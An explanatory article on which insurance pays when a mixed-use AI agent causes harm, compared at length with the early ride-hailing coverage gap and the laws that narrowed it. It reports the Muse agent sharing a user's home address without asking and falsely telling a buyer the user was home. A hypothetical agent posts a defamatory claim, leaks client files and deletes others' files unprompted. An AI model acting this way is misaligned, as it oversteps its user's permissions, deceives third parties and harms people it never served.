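# Insurance for harm caused by AI agents used both at home and at work

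## How does insurance separate personal from commercial activity, and why do AI agents blur the line?

Liability insurance pays the compensation that a policyholder legally owes to someone else, and usually the policyholder's legal fees. In the United States, insurers sell separate policies for personal and business activities. Households buy personal policies, such as homeowners, renters, auto and umbrella cover. Businesses buy a general liability policy for injury, property damage and certain harms such as defamation. Many also buy professional liability cover for bad advice or faulty services, and cyber cover for data breaches and attacks on computer systems.

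An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. A mixed-use agent acts for the same person in both personal and commercial roles. For example, it can answer their family email, run their weekend business and do part of their salaried job. When it injures a stranger or leaks a file, someone has to work out which insurance policy applies, if any.

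### How a liability policy works

A liability policy protects only the people and organisations that count as insureds. In a homeowners policy, these are mainly the policyholder and relatives who live in the home. A sole trader's general liability policy insures the owner for the conduct of that business and employees for work within their jobs. Neither policy counts software as an insured, so an AI agent's conduct matters to the insurer only when it makes an insured liable.

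The harm must also be of a kind the policy covers, usually bodily injury or property damage. General liability policies add other kinds, including defamation and some invasions of privacy. For bodily injury and property damage, the standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which many US insurers use, also require that an accident caused the harm. These policies generally don't cover a claim by a customer who has only lost money, for example because of a missed deadline.

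Insurers then exclude some losses: harm that the insured meant to cause, catastrophes such as war, and losses that belong in a different policy. The business exclusion in homeowners and umbrella policies is of the last kind. So is the livery exclusion in personal auto policies, which applies to carrying people for a fee and left many early ride-hailing drivers with gaps in cover. In most states the policyholder has to show that a loss falls within the covered harms, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. Courts also tend to read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, which matters for silent coverage, meaning possible cover for a risk that the policy neither names nor excludes.

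An endorsement is a form attached to the policy that adds, removes or changes cover, and it takes precedence over the main form where the two conflict. An insurer can therefore add an exclusion at renewal by attaching one page and leaving the rest of the policy unchanged.

The limit is the most the insurer will pay in damages, usually for each accident and, in many business policies, for the whole year as well. If the limit is $300,000 and a court awards $400,000, the insured owes the remaining $100,000.

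Most personal and general liability policies also include a duty to defend, which is broader than the duty to pay damages. The insurer must pay for a lawyer whenever the allegations, if true, could be covered, even if they later prove false. In most states, one potentially covered allegation requires the insurer to defend the whole lawsuit. The insurer can do so while reserving the right to refuse to pay damages. For a household, the defense may be more valuable than the cover for damages, since defeating a weak claim can cost more than the claim is worth. Under standard homeowners and general liability forms, the insurer pays legal fees on top of the policy limit, while many professional and cyber policies deduct them from it.

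When several policies could cover the same loss, there must be an order in which they pay. Primary cover pays first. Excess cover pays the amount above another policy's limit. For example, if someone has a homeowners policy with a $300,000 limit and a $1 million umbrella policy above it, the homeowners insurer pays $300,000 of a $500,000 award and the umbrella insurer pays $200,000. Contingent cover pays only if another insurer refuses, so the claimant may have to wait for the refusal. This order doesn't help a person whose personal insurer classifies the loss as business while their business insurer classifies it as personal.

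### Why households and businesses pay different prices

An insurer tries to charge each group of customers roughly what that group's claims will cost, plus expenses and profit. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an insurer covers 1,000 households, 100 of which sell electrical goods from home. Liability claims cost $40 a year for an ordinary household and $400 for one that sells. To cover these claims with a single price, the insurer would have to charge $76. The 900 ordinary households would pay almost double what they cost, and a rival that excluded business claims could offer them the cover they need for $40. They would leave, and the first insurer would be collecting $76 each from households that cost it $400. The business exclusion protects against this problem, which economists call adverse selection, and keeps premiums low for ordinary households.

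Insurers also use different information to price the two kinds of policy. A homeowners insurer prices mainly on the building, its location and the household's claims history, and asks little about how the occupants spend their days. A general liability insurer asks what trade the business is in, then scales the premium to a measure such as sales or payroll. Either could in principle charge for a mixture of activities, and some insurers sell add-ons for small home businesses, but they first have to know about the activity.

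For most of the history of these policies, insurers could manage the distinction between personal and commercial activity because business left signs, such as a shop, a van, staff or opening hours. An AI agent leaves fewer of these signs. It may write to a customer and to the user's landlord in the same minute, from the same account and under the same permission. Even with a log of exactly what the agent did, an insurer may not be able to tell whether the user was acting in a personal or a business capacity.

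### What people now let agents do

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act on its own to achieve a user's goals. It treats the difference between agents and tools such as a plain chatbot as a matter of degree, since agents act more directly in the world, over longer stretches, and with little human instruction on how to proceed. The paper described agents' commercial impact as very limited in November 2024, but that is no longer true. Meta began releasing Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?* (Hinton, 2026). OpenAI followed with "dots", always-on agents that people can use in ChatGPT and in the workplace programs Slack and Microsoft Teams. Both products run on the same kind of language model as a chatbot,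 but in a loop, so they can take further steps without the user watching.

*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes an early mishap. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him from Robb's account and falsely said that Robb was there. Robb knew about none of this. He later traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions he had granted when connecting Muse to his Marketplace profile. He had assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his address. On another item, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error Meta acknowledged.

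Nobody was hurt, and Robb and the buyer made amends. But suppose the buyer had fallen on dark steps. Selling one's own keyboard looks like ordinary household activity, but Robb regularly reviews consumer technology, tried Muse as an experiment, and published the results. An insurer whose policy excludes business activity could at least argue that the sale was part of his work.

An agent's access also tends to extend beyond its task. The Toronto professor Ebrahim Bagheri told Grantham-Philips that a user who gives an agent a credit card also gives it the history of past transactions. Withdrawing permission later does not take back what the agent has already read. Jason Aten, an *Inc.* columnist, reported that Muse was watching notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. Meta says the user has to turn on two separate settings first. Either way, an agent that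 reads a person's notifications will see those from both family and clients.

Some people even use AI agents to shop for insurance. Hinton reports that consumers' agents now telephone insurers for quotes, though in small numbers. The comparison site Insurify blocked Muse on 23 September, complaining that Muse's results omitted limits, deductibles and eligibility details. A buyer who relied on such a comparison could easily choose the cheapest policy without learning what it doesn't cover.

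### Who is legally liable for what an agent does

A liability insurer has to pay damages only when an insured is legally liable. If no one is liable, the insurer at most funds a defence, and the victim bears the loss. The question of liability therefore comes before any question about policy wording.

The most obvious route to liability is the user's own negligence. Weil and colleagues explain that negligence law generally requires people to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries (other rules govern false statements and purely financial losses). Users of an agent exercise most of that care before any harm occurs, when they decide which accounts to connect, what the agent may do without asking, and whether to read what it sends. According to Weil and colleagues, users may be liable if they know, or should know, a system's limits and still deploy it in an unreasonably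 dangerous way. Meta states in its help pages that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", and a claimant's lawyer would presumably cite that warning first.

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful. If an employee carelessly uses an AI agent for her work, her employer can therefore be liable. It is unsettled whether the law would also treat the AI agent itself like an employee. Weil and colleagues think that courts could plausibly extend the doctrine to AI agents that act for designers or users. That would be a large change for households, since a user could owe damages without having been careless.

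The victim can also go after the maker. Product liability makes commercial sellers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for injuries from products with defective design, manufacture or accompanying information. This route leads to a company with money. The claimant has to show a defect, however, and a court may regard the software as a service and not a product, a difficulty that Weil and colleagues raise for self-driving cars. They still expect liability to fall mostly on developers and providers when a system fails for lack of ability or pursues goals that conflict with the user's. (They list a further strict rule, for abnormally dangerous activities, but it is hard to see it applying to household errands.)

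These routes can all fail at once. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm third parties. If the user and the maker were both careful and the product has no provable defect, the victim has nobody to sue. Gabriel Weil, first author of the 2024 report, has similarly warned about agents that do what would be a crime for a human: "And yet no one could be liable under current law." Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that remark alongside the Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules. Members of Congress have proposed ways to close this gap. A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities, and Representative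 Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

### What courts and tribunals have decided so far

An early ruling came from Canada in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this as "a remarkable submission" and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

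The tribunal member said little about what care Air Canada had taken. The airline had offered no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the member reasoned mainly that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The ruling is formally about negligence, but it comes close to holding that a company is responsible for whatever its chatbot tells customers. It is weak authority because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision, and it concerned a company's chatbot giving information rather than an agent acting for a private person. The argument that a company is not responsible for what its AI says still comes up in customer service. Hinton describes an airline representative who disclaimed a wrong rebooking notice by saying "AI sends those emails".

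Two rulings from 2026 carry more weight, though neither is about injury. On 28 May a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, which had said that a publishing house ran subscription scams. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that the order was an interim injunction, and Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, draws on this ruling and *Moffatt* to argue that the law should treat any AI agent as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. His examples are nearly all companies, where the argument is strongest because a company could otherwise escape liability by replacing staff with software. A householder who switches on a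 consumer product has much less control over how it behaves.

In the American ruling, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 4 August. Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user, and Amazon had sued under the federal anti-hacking statute. The court reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

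This ruling does not clearly make the user, and therefore the user's insurer, responsible. The judges said expressly that they were not setting up a new legal regime for agents, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the outcome depended heavily on the product's design, in which the user's own browser, and never Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. Muse and dots run on their own cloud computers, so a court might treat them differently even under the same statute. None of these decisions settles who pays when a private person's agent injures someone.

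### Dana and her agent

A hypothetical case helps compare the policies. Dana is a salaried designer who also sells refurbished lamps from home. She uses one AI agent for household errands, the lamp business and her job. The agent causes four separate harms.

| Harm | What the agent does | Setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives a lamp customer wrong wiring advice, and the customer suffers burns | Dana's side business | $80,000 |
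| B | Posts a false accusation against a contractor | A household dispute | $40,000 |
| C | Sends client files to a stranger | Work for Dana's employer | $250,000 |
| D | Tidies shared storage and deletes other people's files | No task pending | $15,000 |

The amounts are the damages that the victims could prove, before any lawyers' fees. They come to $385,000.

In Harm A, the customer can claim that Dana was negligent in letting the agent give electrical advice unchecked. Since she sells lamps commercially, the customer may also claim that the lamp came with defective instructions, although courts differ on how strictly to treat sellers of used goods. In Harm B, the contractor would sue Dana for defamation over words she neither wrote nor read, and in most states would have to show that she was at least careless in letting them be published. In Harm C, the clients would probably first seek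 compensation from Dana's employer, which is liable for her negligence at work and might then try to recover the money from her or from the agent's maker.

Harm D is the smallest and the hardest to classify. The owners of the files could argue that Dana was careless to give the agent the ability to delete files in a shared space. But she hadn't asked it to do anything, so an insurer has no errand, sale or assignment to show whether the loss was personal or commercial.

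## What was the ride-hailing insurance gap?

American insurers have argued before over losses that weren't part of any particular task. Companies such as Uber and Lyft use a phone app to match passengers with people driving their own cars, who keep the app on while they wait between passengers. In the early years of ride-hailing, if a waiting driver hit someone, the driver's personal auto insurer could argue that this was commercial driving, while the ride-hailing company could argue that no ride had begun.

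### The death of Sofia Liu

Just before 8 p.m. on 31 December 2013, Huan Kuang was walking home through San Francisco's Tenderloin district with her two children. They were crossing on a green light when an SUV turned right and hit all three, according to the family's complaint, quoted in KQED's *Uber Sued Over Death of 6-Year-Old Girl in San Francisco*. Sofia Liu, who was six, died. Kuang suffered facial fractures and Sofia's younger brother had abrasions, a police sergeant told GBH (2014). Kuang spent several weeks in hospital, Insurance Journal (2015) reported.

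The driver, Syed Muzaffar, had come into the city to work for UberX, Uber's service in which people drive their own cars, and had already completed one trip. His lawyer said he was logged in to the app and waiting for another trip. Uber said he was not "providing services on the Uber system" when the crash happened, according to Autoblog (2014).

The phrase mattered because California's Public Utilities Commission had ordered ride-hailing companies, which regulators call transportation network companies or TNCs, to carry $1 million of liability insurance for incidents while drivers were "providing TNC services". The order dated from that September. The commission took those services to begin when a driver accepted a match, but some companies argued that they began only at pickup, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance and Transportation Network Companies*, a paper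 for a hearing in March 2014. Press accounts of Uber's policy differed in a similar way. Fortune (2014) reported that coverage started when a passenger hailed the driver, and GBH reported that it started only with a passenger in the car. Muzaffar had neither a match nor a passenger, so on either account the $1 million of coverage did not apply.

The family sued Uber and Muzaffar in January 2014. They argued that Uber profits from every driver who is logged in, because it can promise quick pickups only if enough cars are waiting. They also alleged that Muzaffar had been looking at or using his phone around the time of the crash. In its formal answer Uber claimed that he was an independent contractor and was not on the app at all, according to Dolan (2014), in *Uber Files Response in Sofia Liu Wrongful Death Case*. (Christopher Dolan was the family's lawyer.)

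Dolan Law Firm's *Precedent-Setting Sophia Liu Uber Wrongful Death Injury Lawsuit* puts the family's medical bills above $500,000 and states that Muzaffar had only the minimum personal insurance. California's minimum was then $15,000 for one injured person and $30,000 for everyone injured in one accident. Even if his insurer had paid the full $30,000, it would have covered only about 6% of the medical bills.

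Uber reached a tentative settlement with the family in July 2015, and they asked the court to keep the amount sealed to protect the brother's privacy (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Uber reaches tentative settlement in wrongful death lawsuit*). In August 2018 a jury convicted Muzaffar of misdemeanor vehicular manslaughter (Shoot, 2018, *Ex-Uber Driver Convicted of Vehicular Manslaughter in San Francisco Lawsuit*). Neither outcome included a ruling on which insurer should have paid.

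### Three periods and many exclusions

Regulators and insurers came to divide a ride-hailing driver's time on the app into three periods. In Period 1, the driver is waiting for a match. Period 2 runs from accepting a match to picking up the passenger, and Period 3 lasts until the passenger gets out. According to his lawyer, Muzaffar was in Period 1.

The livery exclusion in a driver's personal policy determined whether the policy applied in each period. No statute fixed the exclusion's wording, and California alone had nearly 100 auto insurers. The California Department of Insurance collected six examples of the exclusion from some of the largest insurers. One excluded injury and damage from a vehicle "while used to carry persons or property for a charge". Another had almost the same wording but also excluded "any auto you are driving while available for hire by the public".

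Suppose two drivers, one with each policy, are waiting with the app on, and each hits a cyclist. The first driver's insurer probably has to pay because the driver isn't carrying anyone, but the second's can refuse because the driver is available for hire. The Department read the two wordings in roughly this way. It also thought the first might exclude Period 2, even though a driver on the way to collect a passenger isn't carrying anyone. A court that reads ambiguous wording against the insurer could well disagree.

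The standard ISO form was no clearer. Rough Notes' *Transportation Network Gaps* (2016) quotes it as excluding liability for a vehicle "while it is being used as a public or livery conveyance". A car whose driver had the app on might or might not count as a public conveyance.

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Actuaries Debate Insurance Issues In Ridesharing* describes a debate at an actuaries' meeting in November 2014. Frank Chang, Uber's lead actuary, had read the exclusions of dozens of insurers and said that the most common wordings removed cover only while the driver had a passenger. Diana Lee, a consultant who had worked for the insurers' trade group PCI (the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America), answered that personal policies exclude all commercial activity, including waiting for passengers. Chang's reading fits the wording better, since only one of the Department's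 six examples mentions being available for hire, but Lee's is closer to the purpose of the exclusion.

Insurers sometimes paid despite the exclusion. The Department pointed out that if a driver had a $30,000 limit, the insurer might pay it because litigating the exclusion could cost more. The ride-hailing companies said that personal insurers very rarely denied claims. According to KQED's *Uber's Controversial Insurance Policy is Secret No More*, some in the insurance and taxi industries replied that this was only because the insurers didn't know the driver had been working. KQED also mentions at least two reports of insurers cancelling ride-hailing drivers' policies, which led many other drivers to hide the work.

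### What the companies' own insurance covered

Until March 2014 a driver in Period 1 had only a personal policy, according to Engadget's *Uber now insures drivers (and passengers)* (2014). On 14 March, ten weeks after the crash, Uber announced contingent cover for that period. The cover would pay up to $50,000 for one person's injuries, $100,000 for all injuries in one accident and $25,000 for property damage, but only if the driver's own insurer refused to pay. Lyft said it would do something similar.

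The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of state insurance regulators, compared what the three largest companies advertised in *Transportation Network Company Insurance Principles for Legislators and Regulators* (2015):

| Company | Period 1 | Periods 2 and 3: harm to others | Periods 2 and 3: damage to the driver's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Contingent, $50,000/$100,000/$25,000 | $1 million | Same amount as the driver's own policy, after the first $1,000 |
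| Lyft | Contingent, $50,000/$100,000/$25,000 | $1 million | Up to $50,000, after the first $2,500 |
| Sidecar | None listed | $1 million | Up to $50,000, after the first $500 |

Sidecar's entry also has a limit of $50,000/$100,000/$30,000, and it is not clear when that applied.

The $1 million policies changed during 2014. In March, Uber's policy was excess cover that would "drop down" and pay the whole claim if the driver's personal insurer refused. By November, Chang was describing it as primary, so a victim no longer had to claim from the driver's personal insurer first.

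### One crash in each period

Suppose that a driver with California's minimum personal policy injures one pedestrian, who can prove $300,000 in losses.

| When the crash happens | Personal insurer pays | Company's insurer pays | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1, personal insurer accepts the claim | $15,000 | $0 | $285,000 |
| Period 1 before 14 March 2014, personal insurer refuses | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
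| Period 1 after that date, personal insurer refuses | $0 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Period 2 or 3, with primary cover | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |

The driver owes the unpaid amount. Few people with a minimum policy have $250,000 to spare, so in practice the pedestrian bears most of the loss unless a court also holds the company liable.

Because the contingent cover paid only after the driver's personal insurer refused a claim, this pedestrian would be $35,000 better off if that insurer rejected the claim than if it accepted. The Period 2 figure is less certain for early 2014, when the California Department of Insurance could not tell whether Uber would apply the $1 million limit before pickup or the lower one.

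Much of the shortfall in Period 1 has little to do with ride-hailing, however, because an ordinary commuter with the same minimum policy would also leave the pedestrian $285,000 short. In *Ride Sharing and the Impact on the Personal Automobile Insurance Industry* (Boison, Chang and colleagues, 2014), Chang reported that about half of personal auto policies had injury limits of $50,000 per person or less, and 93% had limits of $250,000 or less. The gap between the policies cost the pedestrian only the $15,000 that the personal insurer would otherwise have paid. The rest of the complaint was that a company earning money from the driver's presence on the road should provide more coverage than the law requires of a private motorist.

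Most injuries also cost far less than $300,000. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Annual Report Concerning Coverage Minimums for Transportation Network Vehicles*, covering 2018, found that 93.7% of injury claims under ordinary personal policies with fairly high limits came to $50,000 or less per person. The contingent cover would have been enough for claims of that size. It would have paid the Liu family, with three people hurt, at most $100,000, a fifth of the medical bills.

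Even when an accident was fully covered, the victim could wait months. After an Uber driver hit a cyclist in Portland, Oregon, on 2 July 2015, the driver's personal insurer took two months to decline the claim. Claims Journal (2015) reported that Uber's insurer was still reviewing the claim in October, although Uber said its commercial insurance would cover the accident. By then the cyclist had sued for up to $250,000 in medical costs.

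### The driver's car, the lender and the lawyers

Livery exclusions usually applied to liability and to the rest of the personal policy, including collision cover, which pays to repair the policyholder's own car. If a driver wrecked the car in Period 1, the personal insurer could refuse to pay, and the ride-hailing company offered no collision cover. The large companies offered it in Periods 2 and 3, but Lyft's applied only to drivers who had also bought it on their own policies.

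The gap also worried lenders, because a car secures the loan that paid for it. If an uninsured crash destroys a car with $12,000 still owed on it, the driver has to repay the loan without the car they used to earn money, and the lender has nothing to repossess. The NAIC records that a credit union association for California and Nevada raised the problem.

Uninsured-motorist cover pays people in the insured car when the driver at fault has no insurance, and underinsured-motorist cover pays when that driver has too little. Uber and Lyft bought $1 million of both for active rides. But a driver hit by an uninsured motorist while waiting in Period 1 might have no claim on any auto policy, even after paying for this cover for years. Health insurance might pay the hospital bill but wouldn't replace lost wages.

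Drivers could also be left without a lawyer, because they had to answer a lawsuit even while insurers disagreed over who should defend them. An injured pedestrian's complaint might not mention which period the driver was in, and the personal insurer might not know until the ride-hailing company handed over its records. Under its duty to defend, the personal insurer could have to fund a defence and only later prove that the exclusion applied. Some insurers argued that the company's insurer should take over the defence whenever the driver had been doing any ride-hailing. If the driver had two companies' apps open in Period 1, the dispute could involve a third insurer.

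Disputes of this kind continue. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that New York City's largest taxi insurer had breached its duty to defend Uber in 23 crash lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Taxi Insurer Failed to Defend Uber in Crash Cases, Judge Says* (2026). The insurer sells commercial cover, so even a policy written for paid driving doesn't guarantee a prompt defence.

### Was waiting riskier than ordinary driving?

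The companies and the insurers agreed that commercial insurance should apply once a driver had accepted a match. They disagreed about Period 1, when the driver is waiting for a match, and much of that argument was about how risky waiting is. Covering it costs a personal insurer little if it is no more dangerous than driving to the shops, but if it is more dangerous, other households subsidize the drivers through their premiums.

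Chang argued that a driver in Period 1 is alone, in a car the personal insurer has already priced, and is often parked or at home. Lee answered that drivers head for busy urban areas to find passengers. Insurers also said the app distracts drivers. The police sergeant investigating the Liu crash said a message is harder to ignore "when that's how you feed your family", and one driver told GBH that she glanced at her phone about every six seconds.

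Milliman, a consulting firm working for Uber, estimated in March 2014 that premiums in Colorado would rise by 0.07%, or $0.70 per policy, if personal policies covered Period 1. Pinnacle Actuarial Resources, hired by the insurers' trade group PCI, instead estimated the extra cost for each ride-hailing driver. For 1,000 additional miles a year, its range was $72 to $97 in Denver and $152 to $205 in San Francisco. For 15,000 additional miles, it was $1,079 to $1,459 in Denver and $2,277 to $3,081 in San Francisco.

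These results are compatible because they measure different things. Milliman spread the cost over every policyholder in the state, almost none of whom drove for Uber. If one policyholder in a thousand did and cost an extra $700 a year, the average increase would be $0.70. Milliman's figure therefore shows that covering Period 1 would hardly have affected ordinary households at the time, but not that the drivers themselves were cheap to insure. An insurer that attracted many of them at ordinary prices would have lost money.

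Pinnacle's figures are larger partly because driving 15,000 more miles leads to more accidents. But Pinnacle also assumed that each mile was riskier. It added 11% for urban driving in Denver and 17% in San Francisco, then another 28% in Denver and 40% in San Francisco for late hours, distraction and other conditions. Multiplied together, these increases make a ride-hailing mile about 42% more expensive to insure than an ordinary one in Denver, and 64% more in San Francisco. Pinnacle's actuary, Laura Maxwell, had no good data on ride-hailing accidents, so she adapted general government statistics and took the drivers' ages from a newspaper article.

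Chang reported from Uber's own data that 18.7% of incidents in Period 1 involved an injury, compared with 21.9% for personal driving in California and 27.2% when Uber drivers were carrying passengers. This suggests that crashes in Period 1 were no worse than ordinary ones, as one would expect with fewer people in the car. But these figures don't measure how often waiting drivers crashed per mile, which is what Lee and Chang disagreed about.

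The ride-hailing companies also objected that if they had to pay first in Period 1, drivers might switch the app on during private trips to get free insurance, or drop their personal policies altogether. Insurers replied that the companies could quickly cut off anyone who kept declining rides.

A Colorado study published in January 2015 was inconclusive because it lacked credible loss data. In its 2018 report, the Massachusetts regulator agreed with Chang, treating a driver's liability in Period 1 as essentially the same as in personal use because there was no paying passenger to injure. It acknowledged that it still had too few policies covering Period 1 to analyse.

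## How was the ride-hailing gap narrowed, and what remained?

State legislators acted before anyone had good data on how often drivers crashed while waiting for a ride request. Colorado passed the first state law on ride-hailing in June 2014, and California passed a more detailed one that September. By the end of 2017 nearly every state had a law, and many of them followed a draft that Uber and the big insurers had negotiated in 2015.

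### California's AB 2293

In June 2014 the California Public Utilities Commission proposed requiring $1 million of cover whenever a driver had the app on (Carrier Management, 2014). The state's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, wanted the same. The bill that passed, AB 2293, set a much lower figure for Period 1, when the driver is waiting for a match. Two insurers' associations sponsored the bill, according to a Senate staff analysis (California Legislature, *AB 2293*, 2014). The ride-hailing companies opposed it until late August, when Susan Bonilla, who wrote the bill, cut the extra cover they would have to buy for Period 1 from $500,000 to $200,000. Uber and Lyft then supported it (Insurance Journal, *Uber, Lyft, Legislature Give Nod to California Rideshare Bill*, 2014).

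The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2293* (2014) requires $1 million of primary liability cover during Periods 2 and 3, which run from the accepted match to the end of the ride. The insurer must defend the driver as well as pay damages. While a passenger is in the car, the policy must also include $1 million of uninsured and underinsured motorist cover.

For Period 1, the law requires primary cover of $50,000 for one person's injuries, $100,000 for all injuries in an accident and $30,000 for property damage. The company or the driver can buy this cover, or they can combine two policies. Before relying on the driver's policy, the company must check that it was written specifically for ride-hailing. If that policy has lapsed, the company's insurance pays from the first dollar. The company must also carry $200,000 of excess cover for each accident.

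Under another clause, the driver's personal policy provides no cover or legal defence from the moment the driver logs on until they log off or the passenger gets out, whichever is later, unless its wording expressly provides them. Insurers called this a firewall, and it settled the argument over what the old livery exclusions meant in their favour. The ride-hailing company's insurer can't wait for a personal insurer to refuse the claim, as Uber's contingent cover had allowed. In Period 1, it is also the only insurer with a duty to defend.

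AB 2293 also requires companies to tell drivers in writing that their personal policies won't cover ride-hailing, including damage to their own cars. After a crash, the company must give the other insurers the precise times the driver logged on and off. Victims can still sue the company for more than the insurance the law requires.

The law took effect on 1 July 2015, 18 months after the crash that killed Sofia Liu.

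### Colorado's law and the compromise model bill

Colorado's SB 14-125, as it appears in the State of Colorado's *2016 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2016), requires $1 million of primary cover during a ride and 50/100/30 while the driver waits (Period 1), with no excess layer. The Period 1 cover can be a full-time commercial policy, an endorsement to the driver's personal policy, or a policy the company buys. If more than one policy applies, the insurers share the claim "on a pro rata basis". The next sentence of the statute calls this an "equal division", which isn't the same thing when the policies have different limits. To protect lenders, the statute also requires the company's insurer to pay for a damaged car by paying either the repair shop or the owner and lender jointly.

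Meanwhile, cities were writing their own rules, which differed widely. The NAIC's 2015 white paper lists limits of 50/100/10 for all periods in Milwaukee and $1.5 million in Salt Lake City. Ride-hailing companies and insurers both had reason to prefer one standard text, and in March 2015 they published the *TNC Insurance Compromise Model Bill* (2015). Uber, State Farm, USAA, Farmers and three insurance trade associations backed it, and Lyft and Liberty Mutual joined them.

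| | California | Colorado | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 2 and 3 | $1 million, primary | $1 million, primary | $1 million, primary |
| Period 1 | 50/100/30, primary, plus $200,000 excess | 50/100/30, primary | 50/100/25, primary |
| Driver's personal policy | No cover unless the wording expressly provides it | Need not cover ride-hailing | Insurer may exclude ride-hailing |
| If two insurers are involved | Only the ride-hailing insurer defends in Period 1 | Insurers share the claim | A personal insurer that pays an excluded claim can recover from the others |
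| Data after a crash | Precise log-on and log-off times | Relevant dates and times | Precise times for 12 hours before and after |

California's firewall is the main difference between its law and the model bill. Suppose a driver's old personal policy excludes accidents only while the car is carrying paying passengers, and the driver hits a cyclist while waiting for a match. In California, the personal policy pays nothing. Under the model bill, the old wording still applies, so the personal insurer might owe the claim. An insurer that wanted to be sure it wouldn't owe such claims had to rewrite its exclusion, which the bill expressly allowed.

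The model bill gave personal insurers a right of contribution, which let them recover money from the ride-hailing insurer if they paid a claim that their own policy excluded. This eased the problem for insurers that had to start defending a driver before they knew whether the app was on.

At the start of 2015, only Colorado, California, Illinois and the District of Columbia had ride-hailing laws, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2015). The National Academies' *State TNC Statutes and Regulations* counts 49 statutes by the end of 2017, with only Oregon and Vermont lacking one. The required limits for Periods 2 and 3 still varied, from $300,000 in New Hampshire to $1.5 million in Rhode Island, according to the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's report for 2017.

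### What an injured pedestrian gained

The pedestrian in the earlier example had $300,000 in losses after being hit in Period 1 by a driver with California's minimum personal policy. Before AB 2293, the pedestrian could collect at most $50,000. Under the law, the pedestrian collects $250,000, with $50,000 from primary cover and $200,000 from excess cover.

In a state that adopted the model bill's minimum, the same pedestrian collects $50,000, the amount Uber and Lyft already offered when a personal insurer refused to pay. The model bill therefore did little to increase the amount of cover in Period 1. But the personal insurer no longer had to refuse first, and the requirement applied to every company, including those like Sidecar that had not clearly advertised any cover for Period 1.

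Even under California's limits, the two layers would have paid the Liu family at most $300,000 for three injured people, while the medical bills came to more than $500,000.

### The regulators' white paper

The NAIC adopted its white paper on 31 March 2015, days after the companies and insurers released their bill. The paper set out two simple solutions. Either the driver could buy full-time commercial insurance, or the company could insure everything from when the driver turned the app on until they turned it off. The regulators thought the first unrealistic because commercial cover for carrying passengers typically cost $5,000 to $7,000 a year. The second required the companies to accept a cost they had so far resisted.

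The other options split the cost between drivers and companies. A state could require drivers to insure Period 1 and companies to insure Periods 2 and 3, or it could have the driver's policy pay the first $100,000 of any claim and the company's policy pay the rest. These options depended on personal insurers selling affordable cover for ride-hailing, which few did at the time.

The white paper went further than the model bill on what the insurance should include. It advised legislators to consider requiring as much uninsured-motorist cover as liability cover, and it described collision cover as necessary to protect the driver's car. It also suggested that companies notify a driver's personal insurer when they approve the driver, which the model bill does not require. Notification would have stopped drivers from hiding the work, but some would have lost their personal policies.

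The regulators also worried about the companies' insurers. Uber, Lyft and Sidecar bought their policies from surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks and face lighter regulation. If one of these insurers fails, state guarantee funds generally don't pay its claims. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, or NCOIL, later adopted the model bill with a minimum credit rating for these insurers.

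Consumer groups and Rhode Island's insurance department pointed out that drivers forget to switch off the app. Suppose a driver with a $250,000 personal limit finishes work, forgets to log off and causes $300,000 in injuries to a pedestrian while driving to the supermarket. With the app off, the personal insurer would pay $250,000. With the app on, in a state with the model bill's minimum and an insurer that excludes all logged-on driving, the pedestrian gets $50,000. In California, the excess layer brings the total back to $250,000. In either state, the driver may have no cover for their own car. The NAIC asked legislators to consider whether drivers who had stopped working should keep some cover, but neither California's law nor the model bill makes an exception for them.

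The model bill's wording may leave a small gap. It sets the Period 1 limits for drivers who are logged on and available to receive requests, but it lets personal insurers exclude anyone who is logged on. A driver who is logged on but has paused requests could arguably be excluded by the personal insurer without being clearly covered by the ride-hailing policy.

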